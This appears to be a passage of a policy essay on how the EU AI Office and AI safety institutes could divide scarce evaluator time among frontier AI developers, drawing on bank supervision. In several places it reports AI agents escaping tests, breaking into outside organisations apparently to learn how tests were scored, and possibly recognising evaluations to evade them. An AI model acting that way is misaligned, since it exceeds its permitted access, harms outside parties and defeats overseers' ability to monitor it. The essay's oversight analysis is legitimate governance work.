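The Commission trusts companies more if they have signed its voluntary code of practice, and mainly monitors whether they follow the code. Companies that have not signed, such as Meta, can expect more requests for information. This resembles the regulatory dividend that the FSA gave RBS. The code at least gives the AI Office specific promises to check, but a signature is a poor reason to check less often, because a developer can sign the code and then follow it badly.

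### The first requests

The AI Office first used its powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent companies requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but the press had already reported the requests by the 26th.) In one set of requests, the Office asked developers of the most advanced models how they protected those models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. In another, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

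Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the recipients of the first set of requests. She said it did not go to every provider because officials had been in close contact with some of them for months, as reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Officials may therefore sometimes have sent a request because they knew less about a company, rather than because they thought it was dangerous.

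It is unclear whether companies had to answer the AI Office's requests for information. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request risks a fine for not replying only after the Commission sends a second request. This made little practical difference because all the companies replied.

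On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Some news reports in October described the AI Office's work as an investigation. But Virkkunen said in November that requests always come first and that the Commission could still open investigations, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). By early December there seems to have been no public sign of a compulsory evaluation or a fine.

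### About 40 people for the most powerful models

The AI Office has about 145 staff, but the unit that oversees the most powerful models had only 36 in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. By late September the New York Times counted about 40, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. If the unit divided 40 people among ten developers, each developer would get four, less than half as many as the PRA assigned to each of its highest-impact firms in 2013.

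The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. EU pay scales also make it hard for the unit to compete with AI companies for experts. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

People outside the Commission disagree about how the unit should use its staff. Chloé Touzet of the research group SaferAI said regulators should focus on the few developers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned regulators not to let headlines lead them to spend all their effort on cyberattacks and loss of control (Dagens PS, *EU blir världens AI-polis*).

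The two positions are compatible, because one concerns which companies to examine and the other which risks. The AI Office could study a few leading developers and still ask them about manipulation or fundamental rights. But each added subject leaves less time for the others, and a unit of 40 would probably have to cover some of them in little depth.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents based on two of its models could carry out cyberattacks when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack. Its investigation suggested that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

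Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, as AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported. Some of those tests dated back to April, about three months before the disclosure. On 20 September an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot during a training run. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused other training and testing of its most capable models that involved software tools.

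At a meeting of the scientific panel in October, Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to such incidents, because its duties depend on placing a model on the market and it generally exempts testing before release. A Commission official said the rules would not apply during testing but would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. This reading is sensible if the aim is to prevent harm, but a company could challenge it in court. The law is least clear for models that a developer has never released.

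### Does scrutiny at release come too late?

A test just before release can show what customers might do with a model, but it often comes too late for this kind of risk, because these agents did harm while developers were still training or testing them. Examining only the finished model would also reveal little about whether the developer kept its experiments properly isolated.

Tests at release are still useful for other dangers. A released model can reach millions of people, some of whom will try to misuse it. A developer that contains its experiments perfectly may still sell a model that helps criminals, so an examiner needs to look at both the model and the company.

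One rule in the AI Act could alert officials earlier. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the computing threshold, or of learning that it will pass it, which could be well before release. Officials could respond by asking how the company will contain the model during tests, but they may not be able to insist on an answer if the Act does not apply until the company puts the model on the market.

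Companies must also report serious incidents, but they can report only those they notice. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, Virkkunen said that companies sometimes seemed unaware of what their own agents were doing and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. An examiner inside the company could check the agents' activity records without waiting for a report. This would take far more time than a short test before each release, and the AI Office has few people to spare.

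### How outside auditors could extend official capacity

Officials can review an outside auditor's work faster than they can do it all themselves. But they also need to repeat some audits to check that the auditors are reliable. Suppose that an office has T days of staff time, needs r days to review an audit and e days to carry out a full evaluation, and repeats a share f of the audits. The number of models it can cover is

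T ÷ (r + f × e).

In a hypothetical example, an office has 1,000 staff days and each full evaluation takes 100, so it can cover ten models on its own. If it instead spends 20 days reviewing each outside audit, it can cover 50 models if it repeats none of the evaluations and 25 if it repeats one in five. If it trusts the auditors so little that it repeats four in five, it can cover only ten, the same as working alone. The saving therefore depends mostly on how far officials can trust the auditors.

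The AI Office can already use outside evaluators, because the Commission may appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to evaluate a model for the Commission. It can demand access for them and require the developer to act on serious results. According to EUR-Lex, panel members should be paid under the Commission's rules for work the AI Office requests, and should be independent of AI providers. There may be few such people, since much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies.

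### State audits, the White House accord and embedded evaluators

In the United States, Illinois's scheme relies on annual audits, while California's relies on a registry of auditors.

An annual audit is a form of minimum engagement, because a developer cannot avoid it by seeming safe. It is not tied to a release date, so it could also cover how a company trains and tests its models. But a fixed schedule does not make an audit independent or thorough. In financial audits, the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. If AI developers do the same, the audit's value will depend largely on whether the law guarantees access to internal systems as well as documents, and whether someone must correct the problems the auditor finds.

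A registry of auditors can help officials keep track of who does this work and, if they can remove auditors from it, exclude those who do the work badly. It does less to stop a developer that wants an easy audit from picking the most lenient auditor on the list.

In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to reports by NDTV Profit and the Associated Press. The companies will presumably choose and pay their own auditors. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so it gives auditors no legal right of access and does not legally bind companies to act on the results.

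Embedded evaluators would work inside a developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. This arrangement seems best suited to incidents like those of 2026, because an evaluator on site could examine a training run or test while it is under way. But it also depends on a promise, and unless a law or contract requires otherwise, the developer can decide whom to admit and what to show them, and may ignore their advice.

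### When a developer pays its examiner

An auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason not to upset it. The problem may be worse in AI than in ordinary accounting, because there are few large developers. An auditor with five clients could lose a fifth of its income by losing one. The shortage of qualified evaluators reduces this pressure a little, since good evaluators can find other work, but it also makes it harder to replace an evaluator who does poor work.

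Evaluators who spend years inside one AI company face the same risk of capture as bank examiners. The Federal Reserve's safeguards, such as limiting how long someone can lead the team that examines a bank, could also work for AI evaluators.

Another remedy is to let officials choose the examiner even if the company pays, as the PRA can with its "skilled persons". The EU's panel goes further because developers do not pay its members, who must also publish their interests. Paying examiners with public money uses up a regulator's budget, though, so a levy on developers might be easier to sustain.

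Officials also need enough expertise to notice a weak audit. In an open letter in November 2026, Pour Demain and other groups urged the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, such as how much computing power they use and how their models perform in tests. Officials could also repeat a random selection of audits, so that no auditor could predict which of its reports they would check.

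## Rules an AI institute could use to divide its staff

Outside auditors can add to an institute's capacity, but the institute still has to decide which developers to examine first. The British institute chooses mostly by how capable the models are, and the American centre has also given priority to Chinese models. Neither has published a rule that would let an outsider predict its next choice.

### Choosing a model or choosing a developer

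An institute first has to decide whether to divide its staff among models or among developers. Laws and testing schemes usually single out models, often by the amount of compute used to train them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should single out large developers instead.

One of their reasons is that compute has become a worse guide to danger. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. OpenAI's small model o1-mini almost certainly fell below that line, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics because it could work through a problem before answering. Compute is also hard to count. If a training run fails and engineers restart it from an earlier point, it's unclear whether the repeated work should count twice.

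Their other reason is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm. Or it might have a highly capable agent that has little knowledge of dangerous biology, and a much weaker model with much more. Evaluators could reasonably pass each model, although someone with access to both could do serious harm. The agent incidents of 2026 fit this argument, because they were partly failures in how developers isolated their tests.

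Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general AI, though they give the figure only as an illustration. A company could try to stay below the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Bank regulators already counter this by checking who controls each company. An attempt would also be easy to spot because there are so few frontier developers.

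Compute thresholds still have defenders. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes that officials test every model above a threshold and restrict only those that prove dangerous. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also treats compute as an initial filter, but accepts that compute becomes less closely linked to risk as training becomes more efficient. Including too many models does an institute little harm, since a light check takes days, but leaving out a small model like o1-mini is a more serious error.

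On balance, it seems better to choose the developer first and let evaluators decide which of its models and practices to examine. That way, nobody has to rule on whether an updated model counts as a new one. But a spending test is a poor way to find a small developer that surprises everyone. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, and admit they do not have a very good answer to this.

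*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) closes part of this gap. It also targets developers, but it includes companies that significantly extend an existing model, for example by training it further or connecting it to tools. A small company can do this with an open-weight model without paying for a large training run.

### Highest capability and largest jump

Testing the most capable models gives early warning of what other developers' models will soon be able to do. But the same few companies usually make these models, so an institute that tests only these models learns more and more about those companies and nothing about lower-ranked ones.

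An institute could send evaluators to the developer whose model has made the largest jump in ability, since that is where their knowledge is most out of date. If a model's abilities have just risen sharply, its developer may not have strengthened its safeguards yet, and the people it could harm have had no time to prepare. However, an institute can measure a jump only if it tested the developer's earlier model. The model with the largest jump also may not be the most dangerous. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous once it completes 90 percent of a set of tasks. A small developer's model that goes from 5 to 35 percent has made a larger jump than a leading developer's model that goes from 88 to 96 percent, but only the leading developer's model has become dangerous.

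### Widest deployment and weakest safeguards

A flaw in a model with hundreds of millions of users can do harm in many places at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare such a model to a large financial institution. They point out that hidden instructions on a web page could make systems across the economy misbehave even if the model has no catastrophic abilities. User numbers are also fairly easy to obtain and resemble a bank supervisor's measure of impact.

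But this rule misses models that a developer uses only in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that rules triggered by "deployment" may not cover these models, and that regulators know even less about them than about released ones. The incidents of July and September 2026 began during testing and training, when the number of public users was no guide to the danger.

The advantage of looking for the weakest safeguards is that the results are easy to use. The Regulatory Review's *What Does Risk-Based Regulation Mean?* (2019) argues that a regulator should balance the returns on its effort rather than the risks themselves. If evaluators find that a developer's filters miss a certain kind of harmful request, they can send examples the same day, and a willing developer can start on a fix. Removing a dangerous ability from the model itself is much harder.

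But an institute can't use this rule to make its first choices, because it can't know whose safeguards are weakest until it has tested them. Following the rule would also waste time on models that have no safeguards but can't do much. The rule works better for choosing among developers whose models are capable enough to be dangerous.

### Fastest growth

Northern Rock, Greensill Bank and Silicon Valley Bank all grew quickly before they failed. A fast-growing AI developer may similarly outgrow its security and its supply of experienced staff. Outsiders can often see its hiring and new data centres long before they see a model.

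Growth is a weaker signal in AI, partly because nearly all the successful developers are growing fast. A company may also gain customers without its models becoming more dangerous, or find a better training method without growing at all. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when progress came mainly from scale, regulators could see who was advancing by following scarce chips and energy, and could roughly predict how capable the next model would be. Progress from better methods gives regulators less to observe.

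### Triggers, random checks and a minimum for everyone

Triggers take little staff time in a quiet year and send staff to a known problem, but somebody has to notice the problem first. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, studied how four environmental regulators in the UK and Ireland dealt with their least dangerous sites. Complaints were useful when a river had turned purple, but largely useless for pollution that seeped in from many places. A break-in at another company is similarly easy to notice. But if a model gives good advice to someone planning an attack, there may be nothing to report until the attack happens.

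Random checks need no information about a developer, so they still work when a developer's score is wrong. According to Black and Baldwin, they take almost no effort to plan, treat firms fairly and can deter bad behaviour if the regulator publicises them. But they can take years to reach a particular firm. If an institute fully tests one of eight small developers each year, chosen at random, each developer has a 12.5 percent chance of being tested in a given year and about a 49 percent chance of being tested at least once in five years.

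Minimum engagement limits how long a wrong score can last, and it also gives evaluators the baseline they need to measure a later jump. The danger is that the minimum becomes too low to matter. Black and Baldwin report that Britain's workplace safety regulator inspected the average firm once every 14.5 years. They also cite evidence that longer gaps between inspections may hardly affect how well firms comply. That evidence comes from fairly stable businesses, so it is weak evidence about AI developers, whose products change every few months.

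Black and Baldwin also point out that in practice "low risk" means "low priority". They ask whether a site is harmless in itself or only because its managers control it well, and whether that could change before the next review. A small developer with a weak model is harmless in itself but could change quickly, so evaluators mainly need to check its capabilities regularly. A developer with a powerful model behind good safeguards is safe only while someone maintains them, so evaluators should look at its safeguards and management too.

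### Twelve developers and 24 months of work

Suppose an institute has two full-time evaluators, or 24 evaluator-months a year, to cover twelve developers, four of which lead the field. A full test takes three evaluator-months and a light check takes half of one. The table compares three ways to divide the 24 evaluator-months.

| | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tests at the four leaders | 8 | 4 | 4 |
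| Full tests at the four fastest improvers | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Light checks at the other eight | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Months in reserve for triggers | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Developers seen during the year | 4 | Up to 8 | 12 |

Rule B covers eight developers only if none of the fastest improvers is already a leader.

Dogwood, a hypothetical developer, ranks ninth. During the year it finds a better training method, and within weeks its model nearly matches the leaders', but under Rule A nobody tests it.

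Under Rule B, the institute tests Dogwood only if it was already on the list of fast improvers. If the list is no better than chance at predicting sudden advances, Dogwood has a 50 percent chance of being on it. If it is listed, the test is equally likely to come before or after the advance, so the institute has a 25 percent chance overall of catching the advance. Even if the list always included the right developer, the institute would catch only half of such advances, because the other half of the tests would come too early.

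Under Rule C, Dogwood certainly gets a light check, but half the time it comes too early. Suppose that a later check spots the advance 70 percent of the time. That gives a 35 percent chance. Suppose also that triggers, such as a surprising score on a public test, independently catch 60 percent of advances. Together they catch

1 − (1 − 0.35) × (1 − 0.6) = 74 percent.

On these figures, most of the benefit comes from the triggers. The light checks add only 14 percentage points and take four months of staff time. A second round of light checks would take another four months and cut the average wait for a check from six months to three, but it would halve the reserve, leaving enough for only one full test.

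Under Rule C, the institute gives up the second full test at each leader. If every leader releases two major models a year, four of the eight get no full test. In a quiet year, the institute could use its reserve to test two of those four fully and give the other two a light check. In a busy year, it might miss a dangerous change at a leader because its staff were at Dogwood.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often small developers make sudden advances. If each of the eight has a 5 percent chance in a given year, they will make 0.4 advances a year on average, and Rule C will catch about 0.3 a year. Rule C gives up four tests at the leaders to do this, so it beats Rule A only if catching one advance prevents more than about 14 times as much harm as an average second test at a leader. This threshold falls to around eight times if the institute returns unused reserve to the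 leaders, before counting false alarms. If each developer's chance is only 1 percent, the threshold without returned reserve rises to nearly 70 times, and Rule A starts to look sensible.

Under Rule B, the institute gives up as many tests at the leaders as under Rule C and catches a third as many surprises, though the full tests would also reveal more about the improvers' safeguards. Rule C seems the best of the three, provided unused reserve goes back to the leaders, because the institute doesn't have to predict which small developer will advance. But someone who thinks nearly all the danger comes from the leaders could reasonably prefer Rule A. The institute could settle the matter with the allocation model, by equalising the value of the last month of staff time everywhere, but nobody knows the values to put into it.

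### The data an institute would need

A workable version of Rule C starts with a register of developers. The institute needs to know about the leading developers' planned training runs, models in internal use, security and the results of their own tests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government before a frontier training run and share their safety results. It argues that the burden would be light because few companies can carry out such runs, and they do so only once or twice a year.

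For smaller developers, staff should rely mostly on information they can collect without asking the developers, such as public test scores and download counts. The environmental regulators faced a similar problem with septic tanks, of which Ireland alone had more than 300,000. At a workshop in Black and Baldwin's project, regulators suggested sampling rivers first and inspecting tanks only where the water was bad.

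An AI institute could also use inspections that others already carry out. England's Environment Agency cut its visits to certain pig and poultry farms from two a year to one every three years, because companies that already inspected the farms for supermarkets sent it their results annually. If a cloud provider or a large customer already checks a small AI developer's security, the institute could ask for the report.

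An institute should treat figures on spending and compute with some suspicion. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that companies can game thresholds when accounting rules are unclear. They also want rules that do not discourage safety work, which could happen if that work counted towards a threshold. An institute can use these figures for a rough first sort, but it should never skip a developer's yearly check because the figures are low.

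### Review, promotion and demotion

How often an institute should review a developer depends on how quickly that developer can change. Some open-weight models already trail the leading models by only months at cyber tasks, so a list of leading developers that staff update once a year could be wrong for much of the year. A short desk review every quarter would be safer, with the full and light tests spread across the year.

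| Status | Work | How a developer enters | How it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | One full test a year, timed for its biggest change | One result near the current best in any dangerous field | Four quarterly reviews in a row clearly behind the leaders |
| Ordinary | One light check a year, on a date it can't predict | By default | By promotion |
| Closer watch, in addition to either status | A full test from the reserve, starting within two weeks | A trigger | Evaluators confirm a fix or a false alarm |

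The "closer watch" status is separate from the other two. This follows the PRA, which separates impact from its Proactive Intervention Framework, and it lets a small developer get urgent attention without permanently joining the top group.

The institute should promote developers quickly and demote them slowly, as under the ECB's rules. One strong result should be enough for promotion, because waiting for an average delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. If more than four developers qualify as leaders, the institute has to find three more months for each extra one, which would soon exhaust the reserve. It would then need more staff or have to admit publicly that it was checking some leaders only lightly. Black and Baldwin note a less honest solution, in which a regulator labels only as many firms high risk as it has the staff to handle.

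The triggers could include a serious incident, a credible whistleblower report, a planned training run several times larger than the developer's last one, or a test score above a set level. Officials should choose that level beforehand so they cannot explain away an awkward result. The AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it aimed to define in advance which results would count as crossing a dangerous threshold.

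### Keeping a reserve

Staff time cannot be saved for later, so keeping a reserve means giving some evaluators work they can interrupt, such as building new tests. In the example, the institute could keep at least three months free for most of the year, enough for one full test, and release the rest of the reserve to the leaders from midyear if nothing has happened.

An AI institute could also spend three months of a quiet year fully testing a small developer chosen at random, even if the light check found nothing. This would show how often light checks miss something. They probably miss things fairly often, since the AI Security Institute describes its own light tests as having low accuracy and advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

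A senior official who runs neither the cyber team nor the biology team should control the reserve, because that official would have less reason to favour either one. The Regulatory Review's *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes* observes that each division of a regulator is likely to call its own area high risk, since doing so brings in more resources.

### When a developer refuses

If a developer refuses to take part, the institute should watch it more closely, so that it gains nothing by refusing. Evaluators can still test its public models and publicly record that it refused.

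Black and Baldwin distinguish firms that won't comply from firms that can't. For every type of low risk, their scheme gives a willing and capable firm a low level of attention and an unwilling firm at least a medium level. A six-person company that wants to help evaluators but has nobody free to do it needs assistance more than pressure. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) suggests shared supervisory services for smaller developers and rules in proportion to their capabilities.

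*Who Can Say No?* proposes that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business with developers that do not want it. This could work well against a developer that rents its computers and needs new capital, but much less well against a rich company with its own data centres. Contracts are also least binding in the most important cases, because a developer facing an expensive halt to its work can withdraw or move the work abroad. The paper acknowledges that only a law will hold developers that do not want oversight.

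*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* (Wills) describes a law that would ban certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. A developer that refused the test would then have to give up the activity too.

### Who acts on the results

Under Wills's scheme, supervisors could inspect internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings. They would have discretion over how to respond, from giving informal advice to delaying a release or, in extreme cases, revoking a licence. Wills argues in the abstract of *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* that governments should grant such discretion only where no other form of regulation would work, and that frontier AI meets this test.

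He acknowledges several dangers, including that supervisors may defer to companies that can offer them much higher salaries, and that their remit may grow until it distracts them from the worst risks. He should be more cautious about one advantage he lists, that companies will cooperate because doing so can earn them lighter oversight. RBS earned its regulatory dividend from the FSA in much the same way. An institute could reward cooperation with less paperwork and still insist on the yearly test.

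The institute need not hold these powers itself. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests that Britain's best option may be to keep its institute as a source of expertise that informs a separate, independent regulator. Some people fear that enforcement powers would make it harder for the institute to work with companies on the science of testing.

The division is sensible, but a warning could easily get lost between the two bodies. The institute should send each serious result to a named official at the regulator, who would have perhaps ten working days to order a change, ask for more evidence or record a reason for doing nothing. The evaluators should retest the model after any fix. Without that retest, the institute could end up like Silicon Valley Bank's examiners, who correctly identified problems that nobody had fixed.

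### Where bank experience helps

Bank supervision offers the most useful lessons about organisation. Supervisors need to prepare for a growing firm before it reaches a threshold, have outsiders challenge their view of it, and follow each problem until the firm has solved it. They can do all of this without a precise estimate of risk.

The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* proposes a permanent team for each leading developer, which would monitor the developer constantly and periodically examine particular subjects in depth. This arrangement would suit dangers that arise during training. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people on each of the eight largest banking groups. Staffing four AI developers at that level would require 60 to 80 people, up to twice as many as work in the EU's entire unit for the most powerful models.

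The essay's case depends on there being few companies to watch. It counts three to six American companies at the frontier and accepts that officials might need tiers if that number grew. Permanent teams for the leaders would also not help find Dogwood, so an institute that copied this practice from bank supervision would still need light checks and a reserve.

### Why scores are weaker for AI

Bank supervisors can check their scores against a long record of bank failures. There is no similar record of AI catastrophes, so an AI institute's probabilities are largely guesses. Suppose an institute estimates that one developer has a 0.1 to 2 percent chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, and another has a 2 to 10 percent chance of causing 100 units. The expected harm is between 1 and 20 units for the first and between 2 and 10 for the second. Because these ranges overlap, nobody can say which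 developer should come first, and a score to one decimal place would hide that uncertainty. Scores can still help sort developers into two or three broad groups, but they should not determine the order within a group.

Different kinds of harm, such as a cyberattack on hospitals and a small chance of an epidemic, are even harder to compare. Baldwin and Black (2016), in *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation*, call such choices "inescapably normative and political". Ministers should therefore set and publish the broad balance between subjects, so that evaluators do not have to decide it implicitly when they choose their next test.

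AI systems, unlike loans, may also respond to being examined. *Who Can Say No?* warns that an AI system may be able to recognise a check and plan around it. A low score could then come from a safe model or from one that has recognised the test. More tests of the same kind would not distinguish the two, so evaluators also need to examine records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

Bank supervisors can accept some bank failures, but a dangerous open-weight model stays in circulation once it is released. An AI institute therefore has more reason than a bank supervisor to check small developers before anything goes wrong, even though it has less evidence about which ones to check.
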